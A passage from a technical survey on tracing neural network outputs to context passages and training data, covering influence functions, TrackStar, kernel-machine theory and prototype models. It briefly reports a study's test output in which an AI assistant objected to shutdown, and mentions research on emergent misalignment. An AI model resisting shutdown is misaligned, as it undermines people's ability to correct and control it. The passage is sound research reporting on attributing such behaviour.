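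Some of this is unsurprising, because directions that two embeddings share usually contribute to their dot product. The comparison with an ordinary sparse autoencoder is more informative, because both methods chose features active in both texts and Cai and colleagues matched the number of features. Removing the features from their own method still lowered the score more on average.

Cai and colleagues' method looks for features in the document's own embedding and in embeddings that small networks predict for a summary of the document, a statement of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. For a passage from Marx, an ordinary autoencoder found that the passage and the question shared "economic theory explanations". Cai and colleagues' method found "surplus value and capitalist profit", but only in the predicted embeddings. A reader could easily mistake such a feature for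 something the search model had found in the passage itself, so the feature needs the removal test before it can count as part of the explanation.

### Retrieved or used?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a passage can match the question and still have no effect on the answer. An experimenter can test for an effect by removing the passage from the prompt and measuring how the probability of the original answer changes. This is better than generating a new answer and comparing the two, because they might differ only in wording.

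Removing one passage at a time can fail when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the question is about the weight limit for the standard rate, and two retrieved passages both give it as 100 grams. The results might look like this, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the answer is "100 grams" divided by the probability that it isn't:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "100 grams" | Log-odds |
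|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| First only | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| Second only | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Removing both passages shows that the model needed at least one of them. Removing either alone changes the probability by at most 0.02, so testing them one at a time wrongly suggests that the model used neither.

Testing every subset of 20 passages would take over a million runs. Methods such as ContextCite instead remove random subsets of the prompt's sentences or passages, record the log-odds of the original answer each time, and fit a linear model. Its weights show how much each part raises the log-odds on average. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the number of runs manageable if only a few parts matter. For the four results above, without a penalty, the fit is

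$$\text{log-odds}\approx-0.16+1.57\,v_1+1.47\,v_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it isn't. Both passages now get credit, but the fit is off by 0.68 in every row. It predicts a probability of 0.95 with both passages and 0.46 with neither. The linear model fails here for the same reason that single-feature attributions fail for similarity scores, because the effect of one passage depends on the other.

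The interaction between the two passages is the log-odds with both, minus the log-odds with each alone, plus the log-odds with neither. Here it is −2.73, and the negative sign means that either passage can substitute for the other. A positive value would mean that the model needed both together, for example if one passage gave the limit for letters and the other said that the item counts as a letter. Checking the linear fit on held-out subsets would reveal either kind of interaction, provided that some of those subsets lack both passages.

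### Correct citations that didn't cause the answer

Many systems that search documents add citations to their answers. A reader can check whether the cited passage supports the answer, but this doesn't show that the model got the answer from the passage, since it may have learned the fact in training. If the model gives the answer "100 grams" a probability of 0.95 without any passages and 0.96 with the cited one, the passage made almost no difference, even if it supports the answer.

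Editing the passage is a stronger test than removing it. The experimenter changes "100 grams" to "150 grams" and asks again. If the answer changes to 150, the model can take the figure from the passage. If the model still answers 100 and cites the edited passage, the citation is wrong, and the answer evidently came from elsewhere. Neither result is quite conclusive about the original answer, because the edit makes the passage conflict with what the model learned in training. The model might rely on a passage that agrees with its training and ignore one that doesn't. The experimenter should also edit every passage that gives the figure, because an unedited copy could supply the old answer.

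None of these tests can detect a passage that should have been in the prompt but wasn't. One of Bouchacourt and Brison's questions was about laboratory monitoring for newborn babies taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. Their system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the monitoring schedule 23rd. The acne passage did not activate the feature for infant health, but it strongly activated those for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance". The passage with the schedule described the tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring".

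When a program copies only the ten top-ranked passages into a language model's prompt, an experimenter can test the effect of the 23rd passage by adding it by hand, but not by removing any of the ten. If the answer then becomes correct, the model can use the right case when given it, and the fault lies in the similarity relation that ranked the passage 23rd.

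## Tracing an answer to the training examples behind it

A network's weights contain only the sum of the changes made by its training examples, whereas an external memory stores each example as a separate entry. If a weight starts at zero and ends at 0.7, its final value doesn't reveal which of two examples added 0.6 and which added 0.1. Researchers can still look for structure inside the network or estimate how the answer would change if the training data were slightly different.

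### Looking for cases inside the network

A team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup down to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons, but couldn't explain how these layers get from a name to a sport. In a later post on the Alignment Forum, they argue that this failure is unsurprising.

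They call a feature that picks out a single example, such as "is Michael Jordan", a microfeature, and one that many examples share, such as the first name George, a macrofeature. In a task that requires pure memorisation, no macrofeature available to the network helps with the answer, because otherwise the network could use it to generalise. The useful values inside the network can therefore only be mixtures of microfeatures. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, one can describe the neuron as 3 times "is LeBron James" plus 1 times "is Aaron Judge", and so on for every name. This description is exact, but it is only a lookup table, and combining 50,000 such tables just produces another lookup table.

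You can write such a table for any network on a finite list of inputs, even a network that follows a rule, so the table isn't evidence of memorisation. Pure memorisation isn't case-based generalisation, because it corresponds to a GCM so sensitive that each case matches only itself. The relevant tasks are those the team calls "memorisation with rules of thumb". For example, adding -s gives most English plurals, but a learner has to memorise "children". Athletes' names are partly like this, since the last token of a name gives some clue to the sport.

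The team suggests asking why a network gives an answer instead of how, and tracing the answer to training data with influence functions.

### From reweighting one example to a similarity score

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

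The derivation starts from the loss $L(z,\theta)$, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts example $z$. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each weight) is zero:

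$$\frac1N\sum_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. To get the effect on the loss for a test input $z_t$, multiply by the gradient of that loss. Reversing the sign makes helpful examples positive:

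$$\text{score}(z_m,z_t)=\nabla L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m)$$

Adding one copy of $z_m$ sets $\epsilon$ to $1/N$, which lowers the test loss by about the score divided by $N$. Removing a copy raises the loss by about the same amount.

We can check the estimate on a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model stores the average weight of nine parcels, 100 grams, and its loss on each parcel is half the squared difference between the stored value and the parcel's weight. We then add a tenth parcel that weighs 200 grams. The curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that the average will rise by 100/9, or about 11.1 grams, but it actually rises by 10. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from an infinitesimal change, and is more accurate when each example has less effect on the model.

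The score has the same bilinear form as an attention head's match score, with $H^{-1}$ in place of $M$. Two examples match if training on them would move the weights in similar directions, after a correction for curvature. Unlike an attention head's score, this one is symmetric, because the Hessian is symmetric.

Correcting for curvature can reverse the ranking of two training examples. For example, a model might have two weights, with a curvature of 4 for the first and 1 for the second, and a test gradient of (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (2, 0) and B has (0, 1). Their dot products with the test gradient are 2 for A and 1 for B. Dividing by each weight's curvature changes these to 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The other training examples resist changes to the first weight four times as strongly, so A's larger gradient changes that weight less than B's gradient changes the second.

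### Influence on a finished model

The derivation assumes that the best weights are unique and that training reached them. Large networks satisfy neither condition, and several studies have found influence functions inaccurate for them. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximate curvature matrix $G$, whose curvature is never negative in any direction. They add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction before inverting the matrix.

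Damping affects which examples rank highest. In the two-weight example, A scores $2/(4+\lambda)$ and B scores $1/(1+\lambda)$. They tie at $\lambda=2$, and A leads above that. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of its average curvature. Here that would be 0.25, and B would lead by 0.80 to 0.47.

The damped score estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model towards an example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were, not what the model would have become if it had never seen the example. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. A document that helped an attention head to form early in training might therefore get a low score, even if the model still depends on that head.

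### Making the curvature affordable

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, approximates it with two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are unrelated to those gradients and that layers don't interact. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which adds another million numbers.

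Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older iterative method that can need thousands of steps for every new test input. Both estimated the effect of a nudge more accurately than plain gradient dot products did. EK-FAC still requires the gradient of every training example. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking a full training set for one test input would take about as much computation as the training itself. Both teams therefore searched only a sample of the training text, and scored it against many test inputs in each pass. They also left out the weights of the attention heads, so they could miss examples that influence the model mainly through those weights.

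Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made each training gradient small enough to store. Their method, TrackStar, has five steps:

1. Compute the example's gradient for all weights except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
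4. Correct for an estimate of the curvature.
5. Scale the vector to length 1, and compare it with the test input's vector by dot product.

This let them search all 365 million passages they had used to train an eight-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, the stored vectors would take up about 48 terabytes.

Scaling to length 1 keeps examples with very large gradients from ranking at the top for every test input. Suppose a third example, C, has the gradient (10, 1). Its curvature-corrected score is 3.5, the highest of the three. After scaling, C scores 0.61, between B at 0.89 and A at 0.45. The scaled score measures how well the direction of an example's gradient matches the test input's, after correcting for curvature. It doesn't measure how much the model would change without the example.

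Chang and colleagues found that the top passages often just resembled the wording of the question template, so they mixed gradients from the test questions into the curvature estimate in step 4. This reduces the weight of whatever those questions have in common. The change is sensible for finding facts, but it means that the experimenter has partly decided what counts as similar. TrackStar's top passages therefore can't show that the model itself ignores the template.

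### Following the training run

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian by adding up each training example's effects on the test loss. One step of gradient descent on example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the loss on the test input $z_t$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z_t)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. TracIn computes this at several copies of the model saved during training and adds the results. It needs a gradient for every example at every copy, and it ignores how later steps change the effects of earlier ones.

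SGD-influence includes those later steps. It estimates the effect of leaving $z$ out of the single step $t^*$ in a run of $T$ steps:

$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(z_t,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$$

Each factor in the product shows how much of the effect survives one more step. With the earlier curvatures of 4 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, 60% of a change in the first weight survives each step, and 90% of a change in the second. If the model trains on A and B in the last step, A's effect is 2 and B's is 1, before multiplying by the learning rate. Two steps after training on them, B's effect is larger, at 0.81 against 0.72 for A, and ten steps after, it is 0.35 against 0.01.

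If the model trained on both examples at every step of a long run, and the gradients stayed the same, the totals would be 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The influence function gives the same scores, because in this simple setting it equals the total over the whole run.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that such methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas most current models are trained with AdamW, which rescales every weight's update and carries momentum from one step to the next. They derived a version of the method that follows AdamW's updates. To test it, they reran training many times, each time leaving out one example at one step. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated effects and the real ones.

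| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helps in every row, but 0.276 is too low to trust a list of top examples. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of a change as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so these methods do worst on examples the model trained on early in a long run. If a model trains on a document in three passes through the data, the document gets three scores, and none of them measures the effect of removing it altogether.

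### The best-learned examples can be the hardest to find

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of this loss contains a factor of $1-p$. This factor falls from 0.5 for a token predicted with probability 0.5 to 0.01 for one predicted with probability 0.99. A sentence that the model has almost memorised therefore produces a very small gradient, and attribution methods can miss it.

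An exact curvature correction could largely offset the small gradients of examples the model already predicts well. Suppose there are two possible tokens and a weight that only one example affects. If the model gives the correct token probability $p=0.99$, the gradient is 0.01 and the curvature is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099, so their ratio is about 1. Adding damping of 0.1 to the curvature cuts the ratio to 0.09. Damping makes influence functions usable, but it also shrinks the measured influence of the examples most like individually remembered cases.

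Yu and colleagues instead computed gradients from the log-odds of the correct token, which removes the factor. Averaging over a long document also dilutes the few tokens that state the relevant fact, so they kept only the highest-scoring tokens. Together, the two changes greatly improved several methods in their controlled tests.

### Methods that don't need training gradients

The approach that takes the least computation is to compare embeddings, either from the model itself or from a separate network, and assume that nearby training examples were influential. BM25, a standard formula for text search, compares words instead and gives rare words more weight. Both methods measure similarity without estimating how a training example affected the model.

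In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the comparison. They train one copy of the model towards its own output and another away from it, then look for the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies. This can work because the influence score is symmetric. In the two-weight example, moving the model along the corrected test gradient, (0.25, 1), changes A's loss in proportion to 0.5 and B's in proportion to 1, the same scores as before. However, the researchers rank examples by the size of the change and ignore its direction, so an example that opposes the output can rank as high as one that supports it.

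| Method | What it estimates | Work for the first test input | Work for each further one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Closeness, not effect | One run of the network per training example | One comparison per stored vector |
| TracIn | Sum of single-step effects | One gradient per example at each saved copy | One comparison per stored vector at each copy |
| EK-FAC | Effect of nudging the finished model | Curvature estimate, then one gradient per example | New gradients, unless processed in the same batch |
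| TrackStar | Aim of an example's push | One gradient per example, then curvature estimate | One comparison per stored vector |
| SGD- or AdamW-influence | Effect of skipping an example in one step | Calculation back through the whole run | One comparison per stored vector |
| Reversed influence | Effect of the output on training examples | Short training in both directions, then two losses per example | The same again |

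*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task. A ranking from a single method may therefore reflect what that method counts as similar rather than what the model does.

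### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) argued that neural networks predict the way kernel machines do, with all the training examples superimposed in their weights. A kernel machine compares a new input with stored examples, multiplies each result by a fixed coefficient, and adds them up to make a prediction.

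His proof follows the prediction $y(x)$ during training. If the steps are infinitesimally small, the prediction changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i L'_i\;\nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)$$

where $L'_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction for training example $x_i$. With half the squared error as the loss, $-L'_i$ is the residual, the label minus the current prediction. The dot product, called the tangent kernel, measures how similarly the two predictions respond to changes in the weights. Adding up the changes over the whole run gives

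$$y(x)=y_0(x)+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

Here $y_0$ is the untrained model, $K$ is the path kernel (the tangent kernel summed over the training run), and $a_i$ is the average of $-L'_i$, weighted by the tangent kernel.

That weighting is the weak point, because it makes $a_i$ depend on the test input. In an ordinary kernel machine, a training example contributes equally to the predictions for two test inputs that are equally similar to it, but here its contributions can differ. Suppose a training example has a residual of 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second. One test input has a tangent kernel with it of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and another has 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. If each half counts as one unit of time, both test inputs have a path kernel of 1 with the example, but the example contributes 1 to the first prediction and 0.2 to the second.

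Domingos acknowledges this dependence in a remark after the proof, but thinks the coefficients still play much the same role. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find it hard to interpret and observe that only the rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. They prefer to leave the residuals inside the sum over time. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) also presents the theorem this way. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for classifiers trained with ordinary step sizes.

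A better formula doesn't settle whether a network generalises from cases, because the contributions can add up to the answer without showing what would happen if a case were missing. Suppose a model with one weight, $y=wx$, starts at zero and trains on two identical examples, each with input 1 and label 1. The weight ends at 1, and by the theorem, each example contributes half of the prediction for input 1. But if the experimenter removes one example and trains again, the weight still reaches 1, so the prediction is the same.

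The same model gives the answer 5 for input 5. No average of the remembered labels could exceed 1, and most people would say that the model has learned the rule "the label equals the input". The theorem covers this model too, so it can't be used to tell rules from cases. The path kernel need not shrink with distance, so the theorem also doesn't imply, as Domingos suggests it does, that networks must fail far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues did find such failures in networks they trained to judge whether parts of a shape are connected, but this doesn't show that all networks must fail this way.

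### What the traced examples look like

Grosse and colleagues published the first influence results for large language models in 2023. In one test output, an AI assistant objected to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this output but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew has to leave. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

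Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many sequences, although a small proportion had far more than the rest. For example, if the number of sequences with influence above some level is inversely proportional to the square of that level, the top 1% account for only 10% of the total. Someone who reads the top ten therefore sees the most striking matches but very little of the total influence on the answer, which is why such examples make the model look as if it had matched the situation to a few remembered stories.

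Their most informative result about case-based generalisation is that a training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. So a sentence that mentions George Washington before "the first President" would do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was". A model that had extracted the fact should benefit from either order. The result suggests that these models stored texts as continuations of what came before, and it fits Lampinen and Chaudhry's observation that fine-tuned models may fail to reverse a relation.

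### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues tested whether models retrieve the answers to reasoning problems from their training data. They used two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They contained the answer to only two of the mathematical questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one.

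The influential documents for a mathematics question often showed how to solve that type of problem. Code or formulas for calculating the slope of a line appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document also tended to have a similar influence on questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models use procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

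The factual results look more like matching to cases, because particular documents contain the answer and the rankings differ from question to question. The slope results rule out a simple vote, because a document with other numbers can't supply the answer. But they don't quite show that the model uses a rule, since a model that recalled worked examples and judged similarity only by procedure would produce the same pattern. The readers that Gao and Gao studied match demonstrations by class in a similar way.

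The method could also have missed remembered answers because, as Ruis and colleagues discuss, the important documents may be too rare to appear in their sample. If a sample covers 1% of the training text, a document with ten copies has about a 10% chance of appearing in it. They consider this unlikely to be a problem for such simple arithmetic. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents with intermediate results that were in the sample but ranked outside the top 500.

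The other possibility follows from Yu and colleagues' later work. A model that has thoroughly learned 7 − 4 = 3 predicts the 3 with near certainty, so that token contributes almost nothing to the gradient of either the training document or the model's own answer. The less predictable words around the numbers make up most of the score. Ruis and colleagues divided the scores by the size of each document's gradient, but this doesn't help if the rest of the document is hard to predict. Repeating the analysis with log-odds gradients would show whether remembered sums rank higher.

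### Influence without the fact

Chang and colleagues tested whether influential passages state the relevant fact, using 5,415 facts such as which country Carleton College is in. TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding passages that changed the model's probability for the correct answer when the model was trained on them for one extra step, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

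Some of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Others supported the answer indirectly, by making a common name or a type of answer more probable. For example, a passage about another American college could raise the probability of "USA" without mentioning Carleton. The model might be matching by category, or it might have learned only that "USA" is a common answer. To tell these apart, an experimenter could check whether the passage also raises the probability of "USA" when the question is about a lake or a newspaper.

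Chang and colleagues also found that, as models grew and trained on more text, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact. This needn't contradict Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models generalise more abstractly, because the test inputs differ. For a question about one college, the relevant abstraction is the fact itself, however a passage words it. One limitation is that the test always used the correct answer, which the largest model gave for only 32.4% of the full set of facts, so for some questions the rankings may explain the probability of an answer that the model wouldn't have given.

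### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Attribution for a single output can favour training texts with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) replace the output with a direction inside the model that represents a concept. They find the direction with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) or a sparse autoencoder. The influence derivation still works because it allows any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so the experimenter can replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the concept's strength.

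One use of this tracing is to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Kowal and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as ordinary influence functions on benchmarks for this problem. Simple probe-based scores approximate it and are more than ten times faster.

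Tracing a concept is useful for finding the data behind a general tendency, but it makes individual cases harder to see. A training document that caused one harmful answer might have only a tiny effect on the concept as a whole. If the traced documents share a meaning but not a wording, that is partly because the target was a concept. To learn whether a particular answer came from a few cases, the experimenter still has to trace that answer.

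## Building models whose matching can be read directly

Methods for tracing an answer to training data only estimate which examples mattered. A model that predicts by an explicit vote over stored cases avoids this problem, because anyone running it can read off the cases and their weights. But the model compares cases using a neural network's learned embeddings, and it can still be hard to tell what makes two embeddings similar.

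### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turned ordinary trained image classifiers into voting ones without retraining them. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every training example through the network, and store each layer's output with the example's label.
2. Run the test input through the network. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose stored outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the test input's.
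3. For each possible label, count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label.
4. Make the same count for several hundred held-out examples and their true labels. A label's score is the proportion of these examples with a count at least as high as the label's own.
5. Answer with the label that has the highest score. This score is the prediction's "credibility".

For example, a network with three layers finds 225 neighbours. If 210 of them are images of a 5 and the other 15 are images of a 3, the count against "5" is 15. If 600 of 750 held-out examples have a count of 15 or more, the credibility of "5" is 0.80.

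The vote hardly changed accuracy, which was 99.1% with it and 99.2% without it on handwritten digits, and 90.9% with it and 90.6% without it on photographs of house numbers. Credibility was also better than softmax confidence at exposing unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier images of letters, its softmax confidence averaged 33% and its credibility only 6%. However, the count uses the neighbours' labels and ignores their distances, so an unfamiliar input could still get high credibility if its distant neighbours all shared a label.

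The method shows every neighbour but not why it matched. In one demonstration, a widely used classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten closest training images from that class showed seven black and three white basketball players. Many of these images resembled the photograph in the ball's position, the players' white clothing and how they held their arms, so the neighbours alone couldn't show which of these features mattered. Papernot and McDaniel then cropped out the ball, and the prediction changed to "racket", which is better evidence that the ball mattered than the list of neighbours is.

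### Prototypes of image parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the vote into the network and used far fewer cases. Their model, ProtoPNet, stores ten prototypes for each class. Each prototype is the embedding of a single patch from a training image, such as a bird's head, so it counts as a case, unlike the averages that psychologists call prototypes.

ProtoPNet divides a new image into a grid of 49 patches and computes an embedding $z$ for each. It compares every prototype $p$ with all the patches and keeps the best match:

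$$s(p)=\max_z\;\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The last layer multiplies the scores by learned weights and sums them for each class. Softmax then turns the totals into probabilities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a stored head with a score of 6.499, and the wing matched a stored wing with 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the total for that species.

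Training has three stages. The network first learns its embeddings and prototypes together, with penalties that draw images towards prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. The training program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same class. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer, pushing the weights between each class and the other classes' prototypes towards zero.

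On photographs of 200 bird species, adding prototypes raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.0% when ProtoPNet's underlying network was VGG-19, but lowered it from 81.5% to 78.0% when it was ResNet-152. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left readers with 30 prototypes per species to examine.

The display shows where in the image each match was strongest, but not whether the patches matched by colour, shape or something else. The location can also be misleading, because the layers below the prototypes mix information from a wider area into each patch, so an embedding displayed as a head may also describe the body or the background.

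### A vote over the rows of a table

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) modifies TabICL, a transformer that classifies rows of a table. TabICL takes all the labelled training rows as context, along with the row to be classified, and classifies that row without any training on that table. Its last step is normally a small neural network. To make KernelICL, Miftachov and colleagues replaced this network with a kernel-based vote and fine-tuned the rest of the model on synthetic tables.

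KernelICL first turns each row into an embedding that takes account of the other rows and their labels. It processes the training rows a second time as if they were test inputs, so that identical rows get identical embeddings. It then weights each training row according to its distance from the test input and predicts the weighted average of the labels. Because queries and keys share one embedding, the matching is symmetric, unlike that of an ordinary attention head.

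Suppose a small table holds six remembered envelopes, with label 1 for the higher postage. One version of KernelICL uses the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\,\|q-k\|^2)$, where $q$ and $k$ are the embeddings of the test input and the case. The following distances are invented:

| Case | Squared distance | Label | Weight, $\gamma=1$ | Weight, $\gamma=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.384 | 0.732 |
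| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.284 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

With $\gamma=1$, the probability of the higher postage is the sum of the weights of cases 1, 2 and 4, or 0.76. The three nearest cases carry 86% of the weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure this concentration with the perplexity of the weights:

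$$\text{PPL}(w)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i\Big)$$

The weights have a perplexity of 4.2, meaning they are as spread out as 4.2 equally weighted cases would be. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 lowers the perplexity to 2.0, which makes the vote easier to inspect but also changes the probability to 0.96. An explanation shortened by sharpening the weights therefore no longer describes the original prediction.

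Miftachov and colleagues tested KernelICL on 55 datasets with two classes each. In the table, relative perplexity is the perplexity divided by the number of training rows.

| Last step | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, same fine-tuning | 82.91 | |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87 | 28.63 |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88 | 28.81 |
| Nearest neighbours, number tuned | 82.79 | 11.89 |
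| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28 | 0.28 |

The explicit vote lowers accuracy by almost nothing, but in a table with 1,000 training rows, a relative perplexity of 28.63% amounts to 286 equally weighted cases, more than anyone is likely to read. Using only five neighbours makes the vote readable but lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. TabICL itself scored 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged its predictions over 32 variants of each table.

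The transformer may also largely determine the prediction before the vote. It processes the labels of the training rows before KernelICL measures any distances, so it could infer that the test input probably belongs to class 1 and place it near the class 1 rows. The vote would then only reflect that inference. The weights also don't give the effect of deleting a case. In the example with $\gamma=1$, removing case 3 from the vote raises the probability to 0.94, but removing it from the table would change the other embeddings too.

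Comparing cases with their nearest neighbours can show something about what the embedding treats as similar. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues measured how much each patient differed from her five nearest neighbours on every feature. For KernelICL, the difference in glucose was only 0.59 times the average over all features, whereas for ordinary nearest neighbours it was 1.21 times the average. Matching closely on glucose makes medical sense, since it is a main risk factor. But a model that first estimated each patient's risk and then matched patients by risk would produce much the same pattern.

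### Matches that people cannot see

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that an explicit vote explains little if the model's measure of similarity differs from its user's. They tested ProtoPNet in two ways.

Hoffmann and colleagues took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and used an optimisation program to change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so that a prototype would match a different part of the image. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach of the bird in the photograph more strongly than it had matched the head before the change, though ProtoPNet still named the right species. They tested the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. At least one prototype's match moved to a different part of the image in 99.5% of the photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18,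 and in 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, which left marks that people barely notice. When they tested ProtoPNet on uncompressed photographs, the scores of the matching prototypes fell sharply. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% when the test images had the same compression as the training images and 44.8% when no test images were compressed. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed at about 80%, it must have fallen to about 10% on the species whose training images were compressed. ProtoPNet had evidently learned to recognise these species partly by the compression marks, but its display still pointed to parts of birds.

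ProtoPNet's explanations arguably described its vote accurately both times, because the stomach's embedding was closest to that of the stored head. But they don't help a user predict what the model will do next. Someone who believed that ProtoPNet recognised a species by its head would expect the same answer for an uncompressed photograph, and would often be wrong. The compression experiment is the more worrying of the two because images from different sources often differ in similar ways.

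Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to fix both problems. With ResNet-18, training on deliberately altered images cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training images from every class made the scores steadier and lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. But a designer can use this remedy only after noticing that compression is a problem.

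### Later prototype models

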